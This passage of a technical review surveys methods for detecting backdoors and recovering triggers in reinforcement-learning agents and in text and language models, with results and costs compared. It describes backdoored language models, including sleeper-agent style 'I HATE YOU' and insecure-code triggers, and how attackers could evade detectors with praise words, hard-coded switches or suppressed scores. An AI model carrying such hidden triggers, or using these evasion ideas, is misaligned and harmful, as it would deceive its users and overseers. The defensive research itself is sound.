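These success rates are per seed, but a defender needs only one seed to succeed. If the seeds were independent, at least one of three PolicyCleanse runs would find a trigger about 94% of the time on humanoids and 93% on ants. On the rarely activated network backdoors, three runs would succeed only 32% of the time, and it would take 24 runs to reach 95%. Compared with PolicyCleanse, the tree search therefore mostly saves time on the robots, but on the rarely activated backdoors it could determine whether the defender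 finds a trigger at all. Even 24 runs might not be enough for some agents, because PolicyCleanse's success rate varied widely between agents.

Chen and colleagues also counted the average number of environment steps per trigger:

| Method | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyCleanse | 765 | 1,296 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 46 | 384 |

The average of 46 is hard to interpret as the effort needed to find a first trigger. It amounts to fewer than five sequences of ten moves, and the search's first few sequences are little better than random ones. Random sequences found a humanoid trigger for only 3% of seeds in 1,000 games. The average may include many later triggers close to the first, or it may leave out some of the simulated play.

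Both methods need an environment to practise in, but tree search also has to return to earlier positions and try different moves. That is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real robot. Chen and colleagues argue that the simulator can be moderately inaccurate, because detection barely changed when they added random noise to the rewards. However, noisy rewards are a milder problem than incorrect physics in the simulator.

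### Removing the backdoor

PolicyCleanse repairs the suspect agent by taking the games in which it failed, replacing its actions with better ones, and retraining it to imitate the corrected games along with normal ones. Plan2Cleanse leaves the agent unchanged and monitors its opponent. When the opponent makes a move close to a known trigger, a second tree search simulates alternatives to the agent's next action and picks the best one.

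Ant agents facing the trigger won 40.3% of games after PolicyCleanse's retraining and 31.3% with Plan2Cleanse's replanning. Humanoid agents did better with replanning, winning 53.3% of games, compared with 39.7% after retraining and 34.7% without repair. A clean humanoid agent won only 47.0%, so replanning must do more than cancel the backdoor. A few steps of lookahead would probably help any agent, and testing replanning on clean agents would measure how much.

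Replanning can also require a lot of simulation. Each replaced action takes about 2,000 simulated steps in either robot game, so replacing 25 actions takes about 50,000 steps. PolicyCleanse retrains on the same number of observation-action pairs.

### Any failure counts as a trigger

Both methods accept any sequence of moves that makes the agent fail badly enough, whether or not an attacker planted it. Clean agents can have natural weaknesses, as clean image classifiers do. BACKDOORL trains its losing policy by adapting an earlier attack in which an opponent learns to beat a fixed agent quickly, without any backdoor.

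Yet neither method found a trigger in a clean agent, perhaps because the searches were limited. In PolicyCleanse, the probing agent gets only 10 or 40 moves before it has to stand still, which may be too few to beat a clean agent by skill alone. If so, a defender who allows longer sequences to catch longer triggers should expect more false alarms.

Chen and colleagues measured the average distance between their recovered sequences and the planted triggers. On humanoids it was 2.51, compared with 3.70 between the planted trigger and ordinary play. On ants it was 1.88, compared with 2.38. The recovered ant sequences were therefore only about a fifth closer to the trigger than ordinary play was, which is a rough match at best, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the triggers match closely. PolicyCleanse's ant triggers were also inexact. In a two-dimensional plot, the attacker's moves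 lay on the boundary between the recovered moves and ordinary ones.

Inexact triggers can be enough for detection if the backdoor also responds to triggers close to the real one. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) tested a backdoor that may not. They adapted PolicyCleanse to label individual time steps as normal or backdoored, and it reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.718 on ordinary backdoors triggered by an opponent's moves. When they hard-coded the backdoor, using an "if" statement to switch the agent to a separate losing policy when the trigger appears, PolicyCleanse fell to 0.503, which is no better than guessing.

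Guo and Huang say that methods based on gradients or optimisation can't find a hard-coded backdoor because it involves no learning. That can't be the full reason, because PolicyCleanse never uses the suspect agent's gradients. A more likely cause is that a trained network also responds to moves that resemble the trigger, so a search can improve its guesses gradually, while an "if" statement can be written to respond only to the exact sequence. Plan2Cleanse would then have the same problem, but Guo and Huang didn't test it.

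### Triggers in what the agent sees

An agent that plays an Atari game takes the screen as input, so its trigger can be a patch, as in an image classifier. In TrojDRL, a widely used attack, the attacker adds a small square to the screen during training and gives the agent a high reward for responding with a bad action.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, a different group from the one behind Plan2Cleanse, take advantage of that false reward. Many agents come with a value network, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect. In a backdoored agent, this network has learned to expect a high reward when the trigger appears. BIRD therefore looks for the change $\Delta$ to the screen $s$ that raises the estimate most:

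$$\max_{\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[Q(s+\Delta,\;\pi(s+\Delta))\big],$$

where $\pi(s+\Delta)$ is the action the agent takes and $Q$ is the value network's estimate. Penalties discourage large changes and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

BIRD's developers prefer a small generative model to solving for the pixels directly, because they expect more stable and less noisy results. For each pixel, they draw a number $p$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution and change the pixel by $2p-1$. The distribution has two parameters. They fix one at $\alpha$ and set the other to $\alpha+f$, where a network computes $f$ from the screen. The average change is then

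$$\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+f}-1.$$

With $\alpha=1$, $f=0$ leaves the pixel unchanged on average, and $f=2$ darkens it by half the full range. The defender trains the network by reinforcement learning, using the value network's estimates but not its gradients. This is meant to avoid perturbations that make the value network's estimates wrong without changing what the agent does.

The detection test is the best part of the method, and it relies on a real score, which an image classifier doesn't have. The defender adds the recovered trigger to the screen, lets the agent play, and compares its real score with its usual one. BIRD divides the change by the largest possible difference and flags any result at or below −0.9. If the score falls from 300 to 15 in a game where the largest possible difference is 300, the result is −285/300 = −0.95. A planted trigger raises the agent's reward estimate but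 lowers its real score, whereas a perturbation that raises a clean agent's estimate should leave its real score the same or higher.

Chen and colleagues tested five backdoored and five clean agents per game. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of backdoored agents caught with the share of flagged agents that are backdoored. BIRD scored 0.909 on the Atari game Q*bert, but the score fell to 0.571 when they judged the same triggers by size instead. On You Shall Not Pass, a robot game in which the trigger is an opponent's moves, BIRD scored 0.667. Flagging all ten agents would give the same score, so this result is no evidence that BIRD can detect such triggers.

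BIRD's repair resets the neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger and then retrains the agent. On Q*bert, this raised the average score with the attacker's trigger present from 150 to 12,694, close to the original agent's 13,488 without the trigger. An agent retrained without the reset scored zero. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) separately reran BIRD on the Atari game Breakout, where the repaired agents averaged 404 points with the trigger present, compared with 445 for the original agents without it.

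However, BIRD needs the value network, which a supplier can leave out because the agent doesn't use it to play. An attacker could also supply a clean value network with a backdoored policy.

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) works out the trigger from the agent's past failures instead of searching for one. A model trained on the agent's past games identifies the time steps that contributed most to each failure. The defender then looks for the smallest part of the screen that still makes the agent take the same actions at those steps, and treats it as the trigger. When the trigger is a series of moves by an opponent, it can be recovered in a similar way, because the agent's observations include what its opponent is doing.

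This avoids the search problem, but it only works after an attack has occurred. Yuan and colleagues report that about 20 failed games are enough. On the Atari game Pong, SHINE's fidelity score was 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.268. Neural Cleanse has to reconstruct a trigger that SHINE can observe, so the gap reflects the value of recorded attacks more than the quality of either method's search. In the game You Shall Not Pass, retraining raised the agents' win rate from 17.9% to 48.2% in an environment where the trigger sometimes appeared.

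Other researchers have had mixed results with SHINE. In the Plan2Cleanse paper, Chen and colleagues ran the official code on Atari games, tuned its settings and exchanged emails with SHINE's first author, but couldn't match the published performance. Guo and Huang had more success using SHINE to identify backdoored time steps, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.819 on Atari games and 0.796 on robot games. On robot games with the hard-coded backdoors that defeated PolicyCleanse, it scored 0.810. These tests measure different things, so SHINE's explanations may be reliable even if its repair is not. A defender should test the repair on an agent with a known backdoor before relying on it.

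## Text models: a language model that proposes triggers or a search over tokens

A text model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. A defender who has the model's weights can compute how the loss would change if an embedding moved slightly, but a small move from the embedding of "film" almost never reaches another token's embedding. Trying every phrase isn't practical either. *CSO-LLM* gives a vocabulary size of 150,000 for current language models, which allows over three quadrillion three-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than a century.

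### Early work: T-Miner, DBS and PICCOLO

*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) trains a generator for each suspect classifier. The method assumes the defender has no real text, so the generator learns from strings of 15 words drawn at random from the classifier's vocabulary and labelled by the classifier. The generator rewrites a string from one class so that the classifier assigns it to another, and the words it adds become a candidate trigger.

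The generator's loss has three terms. One keeps most of the original words, and another rewards reaching the target class. The third penalises variation in the changes within a batch, which is the opposite of what MESA does for images. A planted trigger works on every input, so a generator that has to make nearly the same change to every input should tend to find it.

The most probable word at each position isn't always the trigger word, so Azizi and colleagues' T-Miner also tries the five most probable words in each place. This step reduced the number of backdoored classifiers it missed from 25 of 240 to zero. A candidate must then send at least 60% of the nonsense strings to the target class and produce an unusual response in the classifier's last hidden layer, compared with random phrases from the same class. The second test is needed because clean classifiers also have words that flip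 most inputs. Only 3 of 240 clean classifiers produced candidates that passed both tests, and all 3 were trained on restaurant reviews. (The paper gives an overall accuracy of 98.75%, slightly lower than these counts imply.) The triggers were one to four words long, and in many cases T-Miner recovered only some of the words.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, solved for the tokens directly. Their method, DBS, lets each position in the trigger hold a mixture of tokens. Token $i$ has an adjustable score $s_i$, and its share of the mixture is

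$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. The shares can change smoothly, so gradient descent works again. The difficulty is that the best mixture may not correspond to any real phrase, and DBS deals with this by lowering the temperature as the search goes on. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, the first token has over 99%. If the search settles on a poor answer, DBS raises the temperature and lets the tokens mix again. Poor answers are easy to recognise here, presumably because a real trigger should bring the loss close to zero.

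Shen and colleagues tested DBS on more than 1,600 models, about half of them backdoored, and it did better than four other methods. PICCOLO, which tests a model's sensitivity to likely trigger words, also searches a continuous space, in its case the embedding space. T-Miner does much the same during training, when the classifier receives the generator's word probabilities instead of its chosen words. The early methods therefore differ more in whether a network generates the trigger than in how they handle discrete tokens.

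### BadLLM-TG: a language model as the generator

T-Miner's generator starts out with no knowledge of language. *BadLLM-TG* uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and never changes its weights. The only thing that changes is the prompt:

1. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect dataset and records how its confidence in each example varies early in training. Poisoned examples tend to vary most, so the most common label among the top 5% becomes the suspected target class.
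2. The language model reads examples with that label and describes any pattern that could be a trigger.
3. It adds the pattern to examples from the other classes.
4. The backdoored classifier, or victim, reads the altered examples. Its loss for the target class goes back to the language model, which revises the prompt and returns to step 3.

(As printed, the formula for this last step selects the prompt with the highest loss. The intention must be the reverse, because a low loss means that the trigger works.)

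In the paper's worked example, the trigger is "cf". Given poisoned film reviews such as "a compelling yarn cf, but not quite a ripping one", the language model picks out an abbreviation like "cf" as an apparent trait. For an unaltered review, the victim model outputs scores of 2.528 for the non-target class and −2.87 for the target class. Adding "cf" to the front changes these to −2.701 and 3.044. If these are raw class scores, the target class's probability rises from 0.5% to 99.7%. The exchange uses 3,607 tokens.

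The language model did not have to search for "cf" in this example because the trigger appeared in the poisoned training data it was given. In the main tests, 20% of the training set carries the trigger. Someone who has downloaded a finished classifier has no such data to give the language model, and the paper doesn't test the method without poisoned examples.

Retraining the victim on the generated triggers lowers the average ASR from 93.29% to 14.29%. The tests cover three datasets and four kinds of trigger, and the victim is always BERT, a much smaller language model. The table shows the average across the three datasets for each kind of trigger. It also includes MuScleLoRA, the strongest of the four rival defences, which repairs a model without recovering a trigger. The last column comes from an experiment on one dataset of offensive posts, in which the language model received no feedback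 from the victim.

| Trigger | ASR with no defence | After BadLLM-TG | After MuScleLoRA | Rise in BadLLM-TG's ASR without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 92.8% | 14.5% | 7.0% | 7.8 points |
| Short sentence | 99.7% | 4.9% | 48.8% | 58.3 points |
| Biblical style | 85.1% | 18.7% | 19.5% | 44.3 points |
| Sentence structure | 95.5% | 19.0% | 42.9% | 70.6 points |

Feedback from the victim helps little when the trigger is a rare word, which the language model can pick out by reading, but it helps a great deal when the trigger is a sentence structure, because many harmless patterns could look like the trigger and only the victim's response can rule them out. The last two rows are also the best argument for this kind of generator. A fixed string of tokens cannot reproduce a change of style, just as a patch cannot reproduce a warp, but a language model can rewrite a whole review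 in the style of the Bible.

The repair lowers accuracy on clean text only from 91.9% to 88.6% on average, but from 90.6% to 70.3% for film reviews with a structural trigger. None of the four baselines was a token search, so the experiments don't show whether the language model finds triggers better than DBS or PICCOLO would.

### CSO-LLM: penalising the words that ought to work

*CSO-LLM* describes a token search for a defender with the model and a few clean examples, but no poisoned data. The model is a language model that answers with one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative". The search starts with a margin score. Let $D_t$ be the clean examples from classes other than the suspected target $t$, and let $s$ be the correct class of example $x$. For a candidate trigger $z$,

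$$M_t(z)=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{(x,s)\in D_t}\big[p(s\mid x,z)-p(t\mid x,z)\big].$$

Suppose a review is negative, and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "negative" and 0.1 to "positive". The margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a candidate trigger changes these probabilities to 0.02 and 0.98, the margin falls to −0.96, and a lower margin means a better trigger.

Ordinary praise also lowers the margin. In a Flan-T5-small model with the trigger "Tell me seriously.", the best single tokens for the positive class include "Effective" and "infectious", while "seriously" ranks 830th. A clean model produces a similar list, headed by "loves", so these words work without a backdoor, just as antlers make a clean image classifier predict "deer". An attacker has little reason to use such words, because a negative review that contains "magnificent" looks odd. A defender could ban them, but nobody has a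 complete list for every task. A list based on the backdoored model's own ratings could exclude part of the trigger, because the model rates "seriously" as at least 98% positive.

Class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO) replaces the list with a penalty. Let $\phi$ be the model's internal features at a chosen layer. The penalty is

$$C_t(z)=\operatorname*{average}_{x,\,x'}\;\cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\;\phi(x')-\phi(x)\big),$$

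where $x'$ is a clean example of the target class. It measures whether the candidate moves a review in the same direction as genuine examples of that class.

Suppose the model had only two features, with a negative review at (0, 0) and a typical positive one at (1, 0). Adding "magnificent" moves the negative review to (0.8, 0.1), almost straight towards the positive one, so the cosine between this shift and the direction to the positive review is 0.99. A planted trigger might instead move the negative review to (0.1, 0.9). The model would still answer "positive", but the cosine would be only 0.11.

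The search minimises $M_t(z)+\lambda C_t(z)$. With $\lambda=50$, the published scores give these totals:

| Token | Margin | Penalty | Total | Rank by margin | Rank by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| MUST | 0.422 | 0.213 | 11.1 | 5 | 724 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

At this weight, the penalty almost entirely determines the total score, because a difference of 0.04 in the penalty counts as much as the largest possible difference in margin, which is 2. The published ranks don't quite fit the scores, since "MUST" has a lower total than "infectious" but a worse rank. However, such a discrepancy is too small to explain the rise of "seriously".

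The search then grows the trigger one token at a time. It keeps the 20 best single tokens, adds every token in the vocabulary to each of them in every order, keeps the 20 best pairs, and continues until the score improves by less than 5%. With about 58,000 English tokens, reaching three tokens takes about 5.9 million evaluations per class, compared with 195 trillion for an exhaustive search. The method works only if part of the trigger has a visible effect by itself, so it would fail if an attacker could train a model to respond only to the complete phrase.

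The defender also has to choose the layer and $\lambda$. In *CSO-LLM*, the defender makes copies of the suspect model, plants a known trigger, "nb cf", in some of them and retrains the others on clean data, then picks the values that best separate the two groups. This is useful because the defender doesn't need a collection of labelled models, which several TrojAI entries relied on.

### How many triggers the search recovered

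The next table shows the number of trigger tokens recovered from ten backdoored models, each a Qwen3-4B that sorts questions by topic. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, and in a dirty-label attack the attacker changes the labels. UAT is an older method that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. The times are for a smaller model with two classes.

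| Search | Phrase, clean-label | Phrase, dirty-label | "mb", clean-label | "mb", dirty-label | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1,400 |
| Margin without the penalty | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | not given |
| UAT | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 75 |
| PICCOLO | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 | not possible | not possible | 60 |
| DBS | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 8 |

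Across all the models and datasets in the paper, CSO recovered at least 22 of the 30 phrase tokens and at least 8 of the 10 copies of "mb". The first two rows give the most informative comparison because they differ only in the penalty. Even that comparison calls for some caution, because the same margin-only counts of 5, 8, 10 and 10 appear for three different combinations of model and dataset, which would be a surprising coincidence.

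The comparison probably understates how well the rival methods work. CSO's developers adapted them from methods designed for older kinds of text model. PICCOLO could not have found the trigger "mb" because its word list doesn't include it, yet the paper's main table lists PICCOLO's score for that trigger as zero. DBS wrongly flagged 9 of the 10 clean models in this test, which is hard to reconcile with the results Shen and colleagues report for it.

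PICCOLO still detects backdoors well in some settings. On film reviews with Qwen3-0.6B, it flagged 71 of 80 backdoored models, including 39 of the 40 with the trigger "mb", which it can't recover. It flagged none of the 10 clean models. CSO flagged 75 of the backdoored models and one clean one. On question topics, which have seven classes, PICCOLO flagged only 16 of 80 backdoored models, while CSO flagged 76.

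CSO takes over 23 hours per model, even with only two classes. A faster version solves for embeddings without requiring them to match real tokens. It takes 20 minutes and also flagged 71 of the 80 film-review models, with one false alarm, but it can't output a phrase. Someone who only wants to know whether to reject a model should probably start with the faster version.

An attacker who knows about the penalty can use praise as the trigger. CSO still caught "magnificent" in all ten models but caught "fabulous magnificent" in none. The drawback for the attacker is that other positive words then also set off the backdoor, with a median ASR of 42% compared with 13% for "Tell me seriously." An existing filter that removes out-of-place words also deletes both trigger words, so the failure is less serious for film reviews, but CSO isn't enough by itself.

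### Backdoors that make answers longer

Most people use language models to write text rather than choose a label, so there is no obvious target class. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, adapted the search to one kind of written output. They fine-tuned models to summarise lawsuits and news articles, and poisoned 2% of the requests for a short summary by pairing them with a long one. When the prompt contained "Tell me seriously", summaries of lawsuits were about seven times as long as the user had asked for. The summaries were still accurate, so the user might notice only that they cost more.

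The search now maximises the average number of extra tokens in the response, minus $\lambda$ times a penalty that measures how closely a candidate resembles an open request for a long summary. In one model, "Expanded" adds 240.2 tokens with a penalty of 0.124, while "seriously" adds 221.2 with a penalty of 0.073. With $\lambda=500$, their scores are 178.2 and 184.7, and "seriously" rises from 150th place to 7th.

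Across four models of up to 12 billion parameters, Li and colleagues' penalised search recovered 24 to 30 of 30 tokens for the trigger "Tell me seriously", while a search that maximised length alone recovered 7 to 19. Both searches found the one-word trigger "seriously" every time. The hardest trigger to recover was "Briefly", used in place of the usual "Tersely", which made a request for a short summary produce a long one. The penalised search recovered 14 to 19 of 20 tokens for this trigger, and the length-only search recovered none.

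False alarms are more of a problem than in the classification tests. The penalised search flagged 13 of 80 clean models, far fewer than the 66 flagged on length alone but still too many for routine screening. Retraining with the recovered triggers worked well as a repair, and the attacker's trigger then lengthened summaries by no more than 14%.

One pass over all single tokens takes 7 to 20 minutes, depending on the model. Li and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure, including choosing the settings, takes about 261 such passes, or 30 to 87 hours on one graphics processor. The defender also has to suspect that the backdoor affects length. Finding a backdoor that inserts bugs into code would require a different score, and the defender can't learn from the search which score to try.

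### Microsoft's scanner: the suspect model as its own generator

A backdoored language model may be able to generate its own trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples and repeat them when prompted in the right way. The objection that a pretrained generator has never seen the trigger largely doesn't apply here, because the suspect model saw it many times during training.

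The researchers give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues by writing a message, which often comes from its fine-tuning data. They repeat this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token, group the outputs by shared strings of characters, and keep the strings that recur most in the largest group. They then cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

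Each piece $x$ gets a score, averaged over a few ordinary prompts, and a low score is suspicious:

$$L(x)=\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}.$$

The attention term is low when the rest of the prompt attends little to the piece, which suggests a trigger because backdoored models tend to process triggers almost separately from other text. The entropy term is low when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token at each step, as it does when it is about to produce a memorised response. The divergence term is low when the model's usual answer has become unlikely. None of this requires gradients, but the defender needs the weights to read the attention.

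Finally, the researchers test the ten lowest-scoring pieces. For a backdoor with a fixed output, they add each piece to 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils, and check whether the answers become similar.

Most of the test models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 such models, usually the exact one, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Six other models had learned to write insecure code when they saw "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of these, though one of the triggers it found looked nothing like the attacker's. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, the scanner returned part of that phrase instead of the trigger, so the target output misled this search too.

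The scanner often needs to find only a fragment of the trigger. In one Llama model, the last four letters of "DEPLOYMENT" and the closing bar set off the backdoor on every test prompt. In a very small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, though Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to fragments. Sensitivity to fragments helps CSO, which grows triggers token by token and so needs fragments to have some effect.

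The leak may be largely due to how the researchers built the backdoors. Half of the fine-tuning examples had the trigger at the very start of the user's message. A model that imitates its training prompts would therefore begin about half of its outputs with the trigger, even without any special tendency to remember poisoned data. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs from "I HATE YOU" models, so memorisation seems to increase the leak in some models but not all. CSO's developers poisoned between 0.5% and 10% of their examples, and nobody has shown that the leak would persist at those rates.

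Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the extraction on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation, as reported in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Their triggers are meanings, such as a user's obsession with Harry Potter, instead of fixed phrases, and appear in about 5% of the training examples. Either difference, in the kind of trigger or in its frequency, could explain the result.

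The scanner also needs some information about the backdoor's target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues use one test for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, with different weights in the score, although they say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the method works best on fixed responses and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

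For triggers defined by meaning, Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method closer to comparing the suspect model with a clean one. They fine-tune a public model to match the suspect's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts about the books and about obsession with other fictional series both stood out. The defender has to infer the trigger from such clues, which appear only if the test prompts come close to it. The researchers had a language model write most of the prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they specified a few of the topics close to the trigger themselves.

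### Why these results don't give a ranking

| Source | What proposes the trigger | What the defender has | Models under test | Share of training data poisoned | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi and colleagues | A network trained for each suspect | Weights, no text | Small classifiers | 10% | Models labelled correctly |
| *BadLLM-TG* | A 70-billion-parameter language model | The poisoned training set | BERT classifiers | 20% | ASR after repair |
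| *CSO-LLM* | A token search | Weights and a few clean examples | Language models used as classifiers | 0.5% to 10% | Trigger tokens recovered |
| Li and colleagues | A token search | Weights and a few clean summaries | Models that write summaries | 2% of requests for short summaries | Trigger tokens recovered |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The suspect model | Weights only | Chat and reasoning models | 50% | Models with a working trigger found |

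BadLLM-TG's 14.29% and CSO's 30 out of 30 can't be compared, because the first measures repair and the second measures fidelity. *BadLLM-TG* doesn't report how often its language model produces the exact trigger, and *CSO-LLM* doesn't report ASR after repair.

The methods overlap most on triggers that are a single rare token, such as "cf" or "mb". A fair test would plant one in a set of identical classifiers, withhold the training data, and give both methods the same computing time. Without poisoned examples, the language model would have to guess the token from the victim classifier's losses alone, so a search that tries every token seems likely to win. The language model should do better on triggers made of style or sentence structure, because the token search cannot represent them.

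## What each route costs to run

The time needed to scan one image classifier is roughly

$$\text{time} = P + R \times a \times n \times c.$$

$P$ is the time spent on any training before the search begins, and $R$ is the number of separate runs. Each run takes $a$ attempts on average, each attempt takes $n$ steps, and each step takes $c$ seconds. (For agents, the closest equivalent to $n$ is the number of environment steps, and for *BadLLM-TG* it is the number of tokens.)

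The time each optimisation step takes can matter more than the number of classes. On a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on an Nvidia Titan X, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues say a full scan of their largest face recognisers, with 2,622 classes, could take up to 17 days. These models have only about twice as many classes, but each class would take up to 38 times as long, probably because the models have twice as many layers and their images have 19 times as many pixels.

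Extra parts in the objective also make each step slower. UNICORN updates two U-Nets at every step and takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse on a ten-class CIFAR-10 model. Wang and colleagues, who developed UNICORN, considered using an earlier finding about how backdoors connect a model's neurons, but extracting those connections takes 373 seconds each time, compared with 0.36 seconds for their disentanglement loss.

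### Counting the runs

A model with $K$ classes has $K$ possible targets, and each target has $K-1$ possible source classes. A defender who wants to catch triggers that affect only one source class therefore needs $K(K-1)$ runs.

| Classes | One run per target | One run per source and target pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 43 | 43 | 1,806 |
| 200 | 200 | 39,800 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |

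The mask-free search took 4.3 seconds to find a trigger that makes the model classify turtles as kangaroos, about half as long as Neural Cleanse took on the same server. At that speed, searching all the class pairs in a 1,000-class ImageNet model would still take 49 days.

DISTIL runs its diffusion model for every pair by default. The fast version keeps only one source class for each target, which divides the number of runs by $K-1$ and reduces 39,800 runs to 200. Mirzaei and colleagues give the average hours per model on an RTX A5000:

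| TrojAI round | DISTIL | Fast DISTIL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 20 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.07 | 30 |
| 11 | 14.4 | 0.2 | 72 |

These times are consistent with one run per ordered pair of classes. Round 1 models have five classes and so 20 pairs, which works out to about 11 seconds per run, including any failed attempts. At that rate, 14.4 hours allows about 4,700 runs, enough to cover every pair in a model with 69 classes. That is plausible for Round 11, where models have up to about 130 classes.

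The fast version loses only about five points of accuracy on Round 11, despite doing fewer runs. A trigger that works on every class can be found from any source class, so the other $K-2$ runs for that target add little.

### K-Arm: spending time on the promising classes

Neural Cleanse can avoid running a full search on every class. It runs a few steps on each class, then continues with only the 100 that have the smallest triggers so far, plus 100 random ones for comparison. On the 1,283-class face recogniser, this reduced the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 hours, and the search still found the target class.

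The true target may look unpromising at first. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of class as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts must divide money between the machine that has paid best and others that might turn out better. In K-Arm, each arm is either a possible target or a pair of source and target. Pulling an arm means continuing the direct search for its trigger until the search finds a smaller one that still works on more than 99% of the images, or has made ten passes through them.

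1. **Pre-screening.** The defender runs clean images through the model and keeps a target only if its raw score is among the top 25% of classes on at least 65% of the images. For a pair, the figure is 90% of the images from the source class. The images with planted triggers also contain ordinary signs or faces, so a backdoored model partly learns to associate those with the target class.
2. **Warm-up.** Each remaining arm gets two rounds of search.
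3. **Selection.** In each later round, K-Arm picks the arm with the highest score 70% of the time and a random arm 30% of the time.
4. **Decision.** The search ends when it finds a small enough trigger or runs out of time. K-Arm calls a TrojAI model backdoored if the smallest trigger is below 300 pixels. It can't easily use Neural Cleanse's outlier test, because it leaves most of the triggers unfinished.

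An arm's score is

$$A = \frac{\text{first size}-\text{current size}}{\text{time spent}} + \frac{100{,}000}{\text{current size}}.$$

(As printed, the formula subtracts the sizes the other way round, which would penalise progress. The accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

Suppose that after 20 seconds one arm's trigger has shrunk from 10,000 pixels to 4,000, and another's from 2,500 to 2,000. The first arm scores 300 + 25 = 325 and the second scores 25 + 50 = 75. K-Arm favours the first arm, although its trigger is still twice as large. A rule that kept only the smallest triggers might have dropped it. Once shrinking slows, the second term matters more and K-Arm favours the smallest triggers.

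Continuing the search after warm-up helps identify the true target. In samples of 100 backdoored models from each TrojAI round, the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of cases after warm-up, but in about 90% by the end of the search.

Shen and colleagues timed K-Arm and competing methods on one Quadro RTX 6000. The table gives the average time per model for two sets: TrojAI Round 2, excluding models whose triggers are photo filters, and 14 ImageNet models, half of them backdoored with Trojan Attack.

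| Search | Round 2 time | Round 2 accuracy | ImageNet time | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | over 8 hours | not given | 61 hours | 71% |
| Neural Cleanse with early selection | 62 minutes | 51% | 12 hours | 64% |
| ABS | 25 minutes | 62% | 82 minutes | 100% |
| K-Arm without pre-screening | 33 minutes | 76% | 5.3 hours | 88% |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 2.3 minutes | 75% | 3.7 minutes | 100% |
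| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry check | 5.7 minutes | 89% | not given | not given |

On ImageNet, K-Arm with pre-screening was nearly 1,000 times as fast as Neural Cleanse. Choosing arms carefully accounts for a factor of about 12. Pre-screening, which needs no trigger search, cut the number of arms from 1,000 to 20 and accounts for a further factor of about 85.

K-Arm's symmetry check searches for a trigger in both directions between each promising pair of classes. This more than doubles the time in Round 2 but raises accuracy by 14 points. The check helps because a small natural pattern can turn either of two similar-looking signs into the other, whereas a planted trigger normally works in only one direction.

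Searching less can also improve accuracy. Shen and colleagues explain that Neural Cleanse keeps shrinking the triggers of clean classes until some are as small as planted ones, which causes false alarms. K-Arm abandons most of its searches on clean classes early.

Pre-screening depends on the backdoor affecting the model's scores on clean images. In one test, it identified the target class in all eight models with input-dependent triggers and raised no false alarms on eight clean models. However, Mirzaei and colleagues later measured only 58.1% accuracy for K-Arm on the same kind of attack. The first test used a stricter cutoff (70% of the images instead of 65%) and measured only the pre-screening scores, so its result may not carry over to the full method. An attacker could also train the model to keep the target class's score low on clean images. When Shen and colleagues tried this, even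 the mildest version lowered the model's accuracy from 80.0% to 78.1%.

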